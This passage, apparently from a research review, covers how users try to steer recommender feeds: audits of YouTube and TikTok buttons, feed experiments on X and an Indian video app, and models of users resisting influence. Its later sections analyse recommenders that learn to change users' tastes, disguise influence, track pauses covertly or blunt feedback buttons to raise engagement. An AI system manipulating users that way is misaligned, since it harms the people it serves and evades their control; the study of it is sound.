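A platform's training method and choice of recommender can also make it harder to influence. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies groups trying to influence a platform that trains its model with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's data affects the model much. A group would presumably need more members to have the same effect. In the simulations of *CoSimRec* (2026), coordinated accounts gained exposure with some recommenders and data sets but not others, depending on whether their activity matched the signals that the ranking rewarded.

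A platform may not want to resist. The playlist campaign barely reduced the quality of recommendations, and the engagement-maximising platform in Proposition 4.1 would lose activity if it discouraged the helpers.

### Free-riding

A campaign benefits people whether or not they join it, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. The economist Mancur Olson argued that this problem is worse in large groups, because they are harder to organise and each member has less reason to contribute.

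The book example shows how this could undo a campaign. Suppose helping takes some effort and each person cares a little about the four niche readers. With 20 helpers, any one of them can save herself the effort without affecting the result. If 14 stop for this reason, six are left and the campaign fails. With exactly seven helpers, each is indispensable and will stay if she cares enough. But nobody helping is also stable, because one person achieves nothing alone. Fedorova and colleagues write that majority users have an incentive to take part if they care even slightly about the minority, but that holds only because helping takes no effort in their model.

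This resembles the problem in Haupt and colleagues' model, where minority users skip mainstream videos and none can fix the problem alone. In that model, however, each user does best to stop skipping once the others stop, whereas a helper in the book campaign would always prefer that someone else did the work.

One answer to free-riding is to make helping easy. Adding one song to a playlist takes seconds, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner limit each fan to one change per playlist, partly to encourage people to join. Another is to organise the participants. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of how millions of fans coordinate to influence algorithms, follows Olson in stressing incentives, structure and leadership. Campaigns that large show that free-riding doesn't always stop people from acting together, though fans may enjoy promoting their idol more than most people would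 enjoy boosting a book they don't want to read.

Publicising how many people have joined could encourage or deter others. According to *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024), research on protests has found that some people join because they expect others to, while others stay at home for the same reason.

Some people try to influence other people's feeds without organising as a group. In a survey of 100 Americans that Fedorova and colleagues ran in May 2025, 32 had interacted with or avoided content for this purpose. Of the 20 who had interacted with content, 16 wanted to promote sources they liked or morally supported. Of the 20 who had avoided content, eight wanted to stop material they considered harmful from spreading. By comparison, 68 of the 100 had interacted with content to influence their own feed.

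### Telling helpers from manipulators

Twenty fake accounts that each posed as a fan of a popular book could produce the same ratings as the 20 helpers. A publisher could buy such accounts, and a recommender that used only ratings would respond in the same way. Security researchers call the use of fake profiles to promote an item a shilling attack.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner reply that their fans are real users who keep their playlists almost intact, whereas shilling attacks rely on invented profiles and often damage the service. These differences are a good reason to judge the two differently, but they are of little help to a platform trying to tell them apart, since a manipulator could also make just one change per playlist. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that someone who controlled many playlists could use their methods for private gain, and that stars could use them to become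 even more dominant.

Detecting coordination doesn't show whether a group is authentic either. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that activists can be coordinated and authentic, while a person running one fake account is neither. It reports that researchers have become good at detecting coordination but have had only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic groups. People can also act alike without any plan, as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes. Fedorova discusses the same difficulty in *Collective Altruism in Recommender Systems*, an episode of the podcast Data Skeptic.

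A platform could instead check how people outside the campaign respond. If it shows the niche book to a few readers with no link to the helpers and some of them love it, the campaign has revealed a real audience, whoever organised it. If none of them do, the platform can discount the ratings even if every helper was sincere. This test suits the book campaign because its premise is that an audience already exists. It would work less well for a new song that people need to hear several times before they like it.

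## Whether users' efforts change what they are shown

Unlike the helpers in the book campaign, who could count on the recommender to respond to their ratings, people who try to steer real feeds cannot be sure their efforts will have any effect. Some of the people Li and colleagues interviewed said that pressing "not interested" had little effect or took a while to work.

A user may fail to change what she is shown because the platform ignores her signal, because she is wrong about what the signal does, or because she doesn't notice the influence and so never sends a signal. The first two look the same to her, since in both cases she presses a button and the unwanted recommendations continue. Researchers can try to tell them apart with an audit, in which they send a platform known signals and record what it recommends next. It is harder to study whether people notice an influence, and the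 best evidence comes from experiments that changed people's feeds.

### YouTube's buttons in 2022

Two audits from 2022 tested the same YouTube buttons and reached nearly opposite conclusions about one of them.

The Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of five groups. In four groups, the button sent YouTube a message: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the fifth, it sent nothing. All five groups saw the same button, so comparing them isolates the effect of the message. Mozilla analysed data from 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022. Research assistants compared rejected videos with later recommendations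 to the same person and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to a rejected video.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, used automated accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one topic: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. By the end, that topic made up 20 to 37 percent of the top ten homepage recommendations. Each account then repeated a single action 40 times, such as pressing "not interested" on a homepage video about the topic.

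The table compares these results with the figures in Mozilla's *Does this button work?*

| Action | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Removing a video from the watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% for videos already watched, 30% for recommended ones |

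Liu and colleagues averaged their percentages over four topics, with only about 50 recommendations per topic before the action and 50 after, so small differences between buttons mean little. But the gap between the two audits on "not interested" is far too large to dismiss as sampling noise.

Persistence probably explains much of the difference between the automated accounts and the Mozilla volunteers. An automated account pressed the button on up to 40 videos about one topic and watched nothing in between. Volunteers who rejected at least one video rejected about five each and otherwise used YouTube as usual. Some may have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected, which would have given YouTube the opposite signal. Mozilla's measure is also strict, because it counts any similar video that appears after a single press. Mozilla acknowledges that one press perhaps shouldn't suppress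 a whole topic.

The absolute numbers are also small. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the rate of bad recommendations at about 2.3 percent when pressing the button sent no feedback. If "don't recommend channel" cut that rate uniformly by 43 percent, it would fall to 1.3 percent, a reduction of about one bad recommendation per hundred.

The "don't recommend channel" button provides the clearest sign that a signal was ignored, since its name is hard to misunderstand. About 0.4 percent of later recommendations came from the rejected video's channel when the extension sent no feedback, and about 0.1 percent still did when it sent "don't recommend channel". Mozilla couldn't rule out that some of these users had gone back to the channel themselves, but thought this was unlikely to explain every case.

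Both audits found that the buttons worked less well on the recommendations beside a video than on the homepage. Liu and colleagues found no significant effect there for any action, partly because they always checked the recommendations beside a video on the topic. When an account opened a left-wing video before watching anything else, 41 percent of the recommendations beside it were left-wing. Mozilla suggests that YouTube can rely on the current video to guess what will engage someone, and so gives less weight to feedback. A user who has cleared a topic from her homepage can therefore find it again by opening one video on that topic.

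### Skipping and "not interested" on TikTok

In an audit of TikTok's mobile app published in 2026, Kaplan and colleagues compared skipping a video, as the cat viewer does, with pressing a button. They cloned accounts by recording the data that one account sent to TikTok and replaying it from new accounts. TikTok then personalised the new accounts' feeds as if they had watched the same videos. In a test with four clones, their feeds contained about as many cooking videos as the original's. The researchers could therefore give several accounts the same apparent viewing history and then make them behave differently.

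In one experiment, all the treated accounts began with a history of watching cooking videos. Over the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked it "not interested". This last figure was not significantly different from the share in a feed with no personalisation.

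The accounts that pressed "not interested" had watched each cooking video first, so the button outweighed the viewing, at least in this experiment. This suggests that the cat viewer may be able to watch the video, press "not interested" and still get fewer cat videos than if she had scrolled past. Steering would then require much less sacrifice than in most of the models, where the user has to give up something she would enjoy.

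Using "not interested" didn't always work better than skipping. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, it worked better in ten, and the other five showed no significant difference. The button is also hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts resume watching the topic while others kept rejecting it. They called it a relapse if the accounts that resumed watching were shown significantly more of the topic than the others.

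| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

When a feed goes back to showing a topic that a user had skipped, the algorithm isn't necessarily at fault. Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may well want more of them. But the relapse is a problem for people with inconsistent preferences. Someone who is trying to stop gambling may watch a betting clip in a weak moment, and having skipped one last week does little to stop the feed from showing her more.

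Automated accounts are also more consistent than people. They reject every video on a topic, have no other interests, and never pause over a thumbnail. So Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that real users would get the same results.

A *Washington Post* analysis, reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok’s mental health ‘rabbit hole’?* (2025), gives a rougher picture of ordinary use. Nearly 900 American TikTok users shared their viewing histories, which covered 14.8 million videos. The *Post* compared how common a topic was in the 50 videos before and the 50 after a user watched or skipped a video about it. On average, it took 1.3 skips to undo the effect of watching one video about cats or politics, and 2.2 skips for one about mental health.

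If that is right, the cat viewer could watch her video and undo the effect by skipping the next one or two, so her fear of a feed full of cats may be exaggerated. But the analysis was not an experiment, and people who watch a mental health video to the end may also be searching for the subject or sharing such videos, which would bring them more of the same. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how the app's recommendations work.

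Some of the users in the article had given up on steering their feeds. One said that pressing "not interested" no longer seemed to work on videos about obsessive compulsive disorder, and she had to stop using the app for a while. Another had tried unsuccessfully to get rid of videos about ADHD by scrolling past them. She wanted more cat videos, but said these "disappear really quickly".

### What people expect a button to do

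Many people don't know about the most useful controls. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who used YouTube and estimated that 44 percent did not know about the "not interested" button and about 65 percent did not know about "don't recommend channel". Nearly everyone knew about "dislike", which had relatively little effect in either audit.

People who had used the buttons rated how well they worked on a scale from 1 to 5. "Don't recommend channel" got 4.1, removing a video from the watch history 3.8, "not interested" 3.4 and "dislike" 2.5. Liu and colleagues' audit found instead that "not interested" worked better than "don't recommend channel". But the users' ranking is close to the one from Mozilla's experiment, in which real people pressed the button during ordinary use. Users may be right about what a button does when they press it occasionally, but have no experience of pressing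 it 40 times in a row.

A better example of a mistaken theory is the belief that rejecting one video will remove its topic. Gizmodo reported that YouTube, in its reply to Mozilla, said its controls do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints. Someone who rejects a horror clip because she is tired of horror therefore expects more than the button offers. Mozilla counts the next horror clip as a failure of the control, while YouTube could say the control worked as intended. More data on recommendations wouldn't settle their disagreement about what the button should do.

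Mozilla recommends that YouTube label its controls with their effects, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", and explain their limits. It suggests telling users that "don't recommend channel" will reduce recommendations from that channel but similar channels may still appear. These changes would correct mistaken beliefs about what the controls do, but they would not help a user whose feedback YouTube ignored.

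A more convenient button also gets people to give more feedback. In Mozilla's experiment, volunteers who saw the "Stop Recommending" button gave feedback about 80 times for every 1,000 videos they watched, compared with 37 times for a sixth group that had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was statistically significant only when Mozilla left out people who had given feedback more than 50 times. This weakens the evidence a little, because Mozilla excluded people based on the behaviour it wanted to measure.

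### Feeds steered by written requests

Since those YouTube audits, large platforms have begun to let users describe in words what they want to see. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a tool called "Your Algorithm", which shows a user an AI-written summary of the topics behind her recommendations. She can remove topics or type in new ones. Instagram launched the tool for short videos in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026. Instagram also labels some posts with the interest that led it to recommend them, such as "From Running".

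Threads, which Meta also owns, first let users make requests publicly, by posting messages that began with "Dear Algo". It added private requests in June 2026. A request lasts one, three or seven days, according to *Наступний крок еволюції соціальних мереж* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian overview of such tools. That suits someone who wants to see baseball posts during a tournament, but someone who wants to avoid gambling posts has to keep renewing the request.

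Facebook followed in October 2026 with a chatbot prompt that lets people add or remove interests (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The prompts apply to both the main feed and short videos (MediaPost, 2026, *Facebook Launches Prompt-Based Feed, Reels Customization*). TikTok's more limited "Manage Topics" menu covers 12 topics, and The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that mental health isn't one of them.

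YouTube users can describe what they want on their homepage and save it as a custom feed (Carson, 2026, *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?*). Since August 2026, they have been able to create more than one, according to Hutchinson (2026, *YouTube enables users to create multiple custom feeds*). With several feeds, the viewers with changing moods whom Cen and colleagues describe might no longer need two accounts.

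These tools should make mistaken folk theories less common. A person who wants more sport can ask for it instead of guessing whether beard-trimming videos will bring it. Instagram's summary also shows her what the system has inferred, so she can correct it. But the summary is Instagram's own account of its algorithm, and users can't check that it is complete.

It is less clear how much weight the platforms give to a request. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* says that when someone presses "not interested", the system "will attempt to filter out similar content". It also says that the final stage ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, for example by liking or saving them. A request could therefore compete with predictions from the user's past behaviour. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), a paper on reducing unwanted recommendations, reports such conflicts in data from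 a video platform, where people sometimes flagged videos as unwanted even though they had watched them for a long time.

Independent tests are scarce. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a journalist added snowboarding to their topics and was surprised at how quickly the feed seemed to adjust, although Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. Instagram's tool had no option for fewer advertisements. One person's impression is weak evidence. It also covers only a request for more of something, which is the easy case because a platform that wants engagement has good reason to comply.

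Researchers could use Kaplan and colleagues' method for a harder test, in which a user asks to see less of something but keeps watching it. They could clone an account that watches betting clips, have one clone ask for fewer of them, and let both go on watching whatever clips appear. If the two feeds stayed the same, the platform would be putting behaviour ahead of the request. Shirali's model gives a reason to expect some of this, because the algorithm still optimises for time spent even when the button takes no effort to use.

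A user can also install software that changes the feed on her own device, so that she doesn't depend on the platform to respond. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler et al., 2026) mentions an independent study that used a browser extension to move posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down in X's feed, which affected how people felt about their political opponents. The researchers chose the order, but an assistant could apply a user's own rules in the same way. It could only rearrange or hide what the platform sent, though, and the platform would still learn from what she did with the posts she saw.

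### When a feed stops responding

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment in India on what people do when someone else changes their feed. It took place on a TikTok-like platform with about 200 million users, given the pseudonym TipTop. The platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million randomly selected users with randomly chosen posts, while another 6 million kept the usual algorithm. Users with the random feed couldn't steer it, because nothing they clicked or skipped affected what came next.

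Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that software rated as abusive and that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. The random feed had these average effects over a month:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| All posts viewed | −14% |
| Time spent on the platform | −35% |

If people had shared toxic posts at the same rate as before, shares would have fallen by 27 percent too. Instead, people became more likely to share the toxic posts they saw. Kalra estimates this increase at 18 percent, though the averages in the table imply only about 10 percent.

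This result came from the people who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment. They viewed 49 percent fewer toxic posts than similar people with the usual algorithm, but shared only 34 percent fewer. They also viewed 23 percent fewer posts of all kinds, and in a follow-up survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. Kalra concludes that they sought out what the algorithm no longer showed them.

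The users therefore offset part of the change, but they did so by keeping a taste for content that many people would want them to stop liking. This doesn't require foresight, because a naive user who shares whatever she likes and leaves when a feed becomes dull would behave the same way.

People who had seen very little toxic content before the experiment are a better example of resistance to an unwanted influence. They would have viewed about 10 toxic posts in the month with the usual algorithm. With the random feed they viewed about 13, but they didn't share more of them. The simplest explanation is again that they ignored such posts because they disliked them, not because they were defending themselves.

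Political attitudes did not differ measurably between the two groups afterwards, and Kalra's survey was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. In Kalra's model, users' tastes are fixed, and a 1 percent cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing by only 0.16 percent. This counts against the premise that what a recommender shows people changes their preferences, at least for this content and over one month. But the experiment mostly removed an influence, and the people with the strongest tastes had already used the personalised feed for a long time. Any effect it had on them might not wear off in a month.

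### Opinions that shifted on X

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues tested switching in both directions between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. The algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow and puts some posts ahead of others. The chronological feed shows the latest posts from accounts the user follows. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one.

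Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the algorithm moved opinions in a conservative direction.

| Outcome | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched to the algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Shared Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% |
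| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change. The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved.

Switching in the other direction, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no detectable effect on people's views after seven weeks compared with staying on the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm leads some people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they switch it off. They calculated that after seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds would contain 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

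The researchers infer from this that the algorithm's influence lasts. They did not observe this directly, because no group switched the algorithm on and then off again. The two sets of people may also differ in ways the survey missed. The algorithmic feed is the default on X, so anyone using the chronological feed had chosen it, perhaps because they wanted control. The researchers found similar results after adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics, but they acknowledge that they can't adjust for personality.

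That choice also makes the result more worrying for strategic users, because the people whose opinions changed were those who had already taken a step to control what they saw. Once they were back on the algorithmic feed, they didn't fully offset its influence. Some made it last longer by following new accounts, which is one of the most explicit signals a user can send. If they saw this as improving their feeds, they succeeded by their own standards.

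Gauthier and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they had noticed a slant in the feed or a change in their own views. Participants knew which feed they were on, and some may have found the new posts convincing and willingly changed their minds. But the slant would have been easy to miss, since conservative posts made up about 17 percent of the algorithmic feed and 15 percent of the chronological one. The share of posts from news organisations changed much more, falling from 27 percent to 11, but people seldom notice what is missing from a feed.

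The controls that platforms offer, such as a "not interested" button or typed requests, wouldn't help a user who hadn't noticed her opinions shifting, because she would have no reason to use them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's reactive user can tell how far her opinions have drifted, but few real people keep track of theirs, and a shift of 0.12 standard deviations over seven weeks would be hard to detect without a record. Even a user who detected it and switched to the chronological feed would keep getting posts from the activists she had started to follow unless she also unfollowed them.

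## Whether foresight removes the incentive to manipulate

The people whose opinions shifted on X may not have noticed the shift. A user who looks ahead is a better test of the tampering argument, because premise 5 is that the user responds by a fixed rule, and she does not. Kasirzadeh and Evans built this premise into their simulation.

A user's foresight doesn't by itself remove the recommender's incentive to change her tastes. She also has to notice the influence, prefer her present tastes to the changed ones, and be able to block the change through her actions. Blocking it has to leave her better off over her own planning horizon. The recommender also has to learn that she will resist, or it will keep trying to change her tastes.

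### A constructed example

The following example and its numbers are invented. In each round, a recommender shows a user one item. She clicks on a neutral item with probability 0.6 and on a provocative one with probability $c$. Clicking on a provocative item permanently changes her taste, and the recommender can then get clicks from her at a rate of 0.9 instead of 0.6.

Showing a provocative item costs the recommender $0.6-c$ clicks now. With probability $c$, it gains 0.3 clicks in every later round. If $N=g/(1-g)$ is the discounted number of later rounds, provocation pays when

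$$0.3\,c\,N>0.6-c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad N>\frac{0.6-c}{0.3\,c}.$$

A passive user clicks whenever an item tempts her. If provocative items tempt her 40 percent of the time, the threshold is only 1.7 later rounds, so almost any recommender that looks past the next click or two will provoke her. If she clicks 10 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 16.7 rounds, and if she never clicks, no number of later rounds makes provocation worthwhile.

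The user's foresight mainly affects premise 4, that changing her brings in enough engagement to outweigh what the recommender loses by trying. Each time she refuses a recommendation, the recommender loses a click and the recommendation fails to change her as intended. Her foresight doesn't affect premise 1, that the recommender maximises engagement over a long horizon.

### Noticing the influence, and minding it

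The user can refuse only the provocative items she recognises. If she recognises and refuses some of them, but clicks on the rest whenever they tempt her, the thresholds are as follows.

| Provocative items she recognises | Her click rate, $c$ | Later rounds needed for provocation to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Half | 0.2 | 6.7 |
| Three-quarters | 0.1 | 16.7 |
| All | 0 | Never |

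Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender makes 30 recommendations with a discount factor of 0.999. To remove its incentive to manipulate from the start of such a session, a user would have to recognise about 84 percent of the provocative items. This would be difficult, because people often don't notice such influence at all.

These thresholds assume that the change in taste is permanent. If the new taste faded by a tenth each round, its total effect would be at most ten rounds' worth of extra clicks. Recognising three-quarters of the items would then be enough to deter even the most patient recommender.

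A user who notices the influence may also welcome it. If she judges each future round by the tastes she will have at the time, and enjoys whatever she clicks on, the change in her tastes raises her enjoyment from 0.6 to 0.9 per round, along with the recommender's clicks. The further ahead she looks, the more she wants this change. She might even click on provocative items that don't tempt her. If each such click lowers her enjoyment by 1, it is worthwhile once she looks more than 3.3 later rounds ahead.

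People deliberately change their own tastes when they make themselves listen to jazz until they like it. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, consumers know that consuming something now will make them want more of it later, and they plan accordingly. Some knowingly become addicted. So foresight leads a user to defend her present tastes only if she judges future outcomes by those tastes.

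### Blocking the change

The constructed example makes manipulation easier for the user to avoid, because only a click can change her. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommendation from the opposing side polarises the user whether or not she clicks.

Suppose instead that just seeing a provocative item changes her with probability 0.4. If she refuses to click, the recommender loses the full 0.6 clicks now but still gains an average of $0.4\times0.3=0.12$ clicks in each later round. It therefore recovers the lost clicks after $0.6/0.12=5$ later rounds, and refusing to click can't raise that threshold any higher. If exposure changed her with probability 0.1, refusing would raise the threshold to 20.

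Premise 3, that what the recommender shows a user changes her preferences, therefore deserves the closest examination. A strategic user can make it false when the influence depends on things she chooses to do, such as watching a long video to the end. She has much less control over the influence of a headline, because she has already read it by the time she decides whether to click.

She can still quit, and if she does so for good with probability 0.1 after each provocative item, the recommender's threshold for provoking her rises from 5 later rounds to 12.5. If that probability is one in six or more, provoking her is never worthwhile. Quitting is a stronger deterrent than refusing because the recommender loses all her later clicks instead of one. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated users could not quit, but some of the people Li and colleagues interviewed had done so. The threat of quitting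 deters the recommender only if it can connect departures to the items that caused them.

A strategic user has to use any defence before the recommender changes her tastes. Premise 2, that engagement depends on preferences, is weaker while she is resisting, because her clicks depend on her plans as well as her tastes. Once her tastes have changed, she likes the new items and has no reason to withhold clicks from them.

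### Whether refusing is worth the cost

The earlier case, in which only clicks change her, shows what she loses by refusing. If a click on an item she likes is worth 1, her neutral feed gives her 0.6 per round. The feed she would get after the change is worth 0.4 by her present tastes.

When a provocative item tempts her, she can click, which gives her 1 now and 0.4 in every later round. Or she can refuse and get nothing now. What she gets afterwards depends on how persistent the recommender is:

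- If it gives up after one provocative item, she gets 0.6 in every later round. Refusing pays if she looks more than 5 later rounds ahead.
- If it shows three provocative items before giving up, she has to look about 10 later rounds ahead.
- If it never gives up, refusing gets her nothing, and she does better to click however patient she is.

This resembles the critical horizon in Shirali's model, except that here the user risks a change of taste instead of a run of distracting songs. A recommender gains from provoking a passive user if it looks at least 1.7 rounds ahead, but the user must look 5 or 10 rounds ahead before refusing is worthwhile. Many people may fall short of that threshold, since the phone users whom Allcott and colleagues studied predicted their own habits quite well and still did little about them in advance.

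### A recommender that learns who resists

Premise 6 is that the recommender's learning method finds the most rewarding policy. Q-learning, which Kasirzadeh and Evans used, is guaranteed to do this only if the user's way of responding stays fixed. The guarantee fails if she keeps adjusting to the recommender. If she settles into a fixed habit, it holds again, and the recommender learns its best response to that habit. If she always refuses to click manipulative recommendations, and only clicks can change her, the recommender's best response is not to try to manipulate her.

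But the recommender first has to learn what kind of user she is. Suppose half of all users are vigilant and never click on provocative items, while the other half are passive and click on 40 percent of them. A recommender with $N=20$ gains from showing provocative items as long as the probability that the user is passive exceeds 21 percent. That probability starts at 50 percent and falls to 37.5, 26.5 and 17.8 percent after one, two and three provocative items without a click. The recommender therefore stops showing them if the user hasn't clicked on any of the first three.

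The vigilant user keeps her tastes but misses three neutral items worth 1.8 in total. A passive user has a 78 percent chance of having her tastes changed. If vigilant users consider more than about 10 later rounds, refusing all three items is their best choice, so neither they nor the recommender can gain by changing strategy.

Vigilant users can also protect passive ones. A recommender with $N=6$ would provoke everyone if all users were passive. When half are vigilant, it provokes no one, because provocation benefits this recommender only if the user is at least 54 percent likely to be passive. The protection disappears if the platform can tell the two groups apart beforehand, for example by comparing new users with people who behaved like them.

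The outcome also depends on who commits first. If the recommender could commit to provoking every user until she clicked, even vigilant users would do best to give in the first time an item tempted them, unless they had a better alternative. An algorithm that keeps learning about each user can't credibly commit to this, because it stops once provocation is no longer worthwhile. A cruder system, trained on passive users and never updated, might keep provoking users until they clicked, even if nobody had planned it.

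### Disguise, hidden measurement and missing buttons

A platform could respond to vigilant users by leaving them alone. It could also make its influence harder to recognise or a refusal harder to express.

In the constructed example, disguising the items so that she recognises half of them instead of three-quarters lowers the threshold from 16.7 to 6.7 later rounds. This could happen without anyone intending it, because she clicks on the provocative items she fails to recognise, and an algorithm that learns from clicks will show her more of those. Her vigilance could therefore select for influence she doesn't notice.

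When users ration their likes, a platform that switches to tracking dwell time gets more honest data, at least for a while. A user who doesn't know that her pauses are tracked can't withhold that information. Even if she refused to click on the items that tempt her, a recommender that could change tastes would learn from her pauses which ones to try again, perhaps in another form or late at night.

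Shirali's model gives the clearest example of a platform's incentive to remove a signal. In the example with calm music and a distracting singer, a "not for me" button that took a little effort to press reduced how far ahead a listener had to look to get calm music from 10 steps to 6. A listener who looks eight steps ahead therefore gets calm music if the button exists and listens to the singer indefinitely if it doesn't. Since the singer holds her twice as long, removing the button eventually doubles the time the platform gets from her. She loses only a tenth of her reward at each step, which may not be enough to drive her away.

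A recommender that only chooses items can't remove the "not interested" button, but it might learn to discourage people from using it. If users who see no result from the button give up on it and keep watching, a long-horizon algorithm has an incentive to respond weakly. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so discouraging users could count as user tampering under their definition. There is no direct evidence that any platform's algorithm has learned this. Instagram, Threads and YouTube have recently added controls, the opposite of what a platform interested only in viewing time would do in Shirali's model. These platforms may care about keeping users for years, or about regulators.

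Cen and colleagues' definition of a trustworthy platform assumes that the user's payoffs are fixed, which leaves a loophole when her tastes change. After a successful provocation, the user clicks on 90 percent of what she sees, enjoys it by her new standards and has no reason to plan. The definition would therefore count a platform as trustworthy once it had finished changing her tastes. To close the loophole, the definition would have to specify which tastes count, such as those she had when she joined.

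### Mistaking teaching for plain preference

A user who refuses a recommendation to protect her tastes is deliberately sending a message, but the recommender may treat the refusal as simple dislike. Researchers who study how people teach robots have examined this kind of misinterpretation.

In a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what determines it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with office supplies. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

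Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to a person and a staple 0.51. Considering only what she makes herself, she would choose two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this choice at face value infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that she likes both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 from the robot's. In equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

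Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach instead of doing what they like best. In a navigation task with simulated humans, they found that a robot learned most from such teaching when it modelled people as fairly rational, and less when it modelled them as choosing randomly or perfectly.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is riskier for a robot to assume that a person is teaching it than to assume that she is just pursuing her goal. They call the person pedagogic in the first case and literal in the second, and they give the robot the same label as the kind of person it expects.

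In one example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If it may, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot starts from even odds and sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain, and when the person was actually literal, it may be certain of something false. A recommender could make the same mistake if it treated a skipped cat video as a deliberate signal when the user had only gone to answer the door.

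Milli and Dragan prove that the payoff the human and the robot share never rises from one line of this list to the next:

1. The human teaches, and the robot expects a teacher.
2. The human teaches, but the robot takes her literally.
3. The human is literal, and the robot takes her literally.
4. The human is literal, but the robot takes her for a teacher.

The first and last steps down the list hold because each robot responds as well as possible to the type of human it is designed for. The middle step holds because teaching a literal robot works at least as well as not teaching it. Mistaking a teaching human for a literal one is therefore safer than the reverse mistake.

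A test of this theory used data from 60 people who had guided a figure across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others also earned points if a learner did well after watching them. The pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers, as the theory predicts. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, though this difference was not significant. One reason is that people given the same instructions behaved differently. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal one for only 70 percent of those asked to teach.

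A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Milli and Dragan construct two models of nine observations. The better predictor makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as the other does, but it gives the people's true goals a joint probability of 12.5 percent, compared with 14.8 percent under the worse predictor, after correcting an exponent in the printed proof. A platform that chooses its user model by how well it predicts clicks could therefore choose the one that infers users' goals less accurately.

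Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the user and the recommender share a payoff and that the user's preferences stay the same, so it doesn't cover tampering with those preferences. Milli and Dragan's ranking no longer holds if the recommender wants clicks and the user wants to keep her tastes as they are, because the ranking's first and last steps depend on the recommender's payoff and its middle step depends on the user's.

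The user can then be worse off if the recommender understands her. A recommender that takes her refusals literally infers that provocative items bore her and stops showing them, which is what she wants. If it instead correctly recognises her refusals as deliberate resistance, it infers that the items tempt her. If it gains by changing her, that inference gives it a reason to try again.

### Sophisticated consumers in economic models

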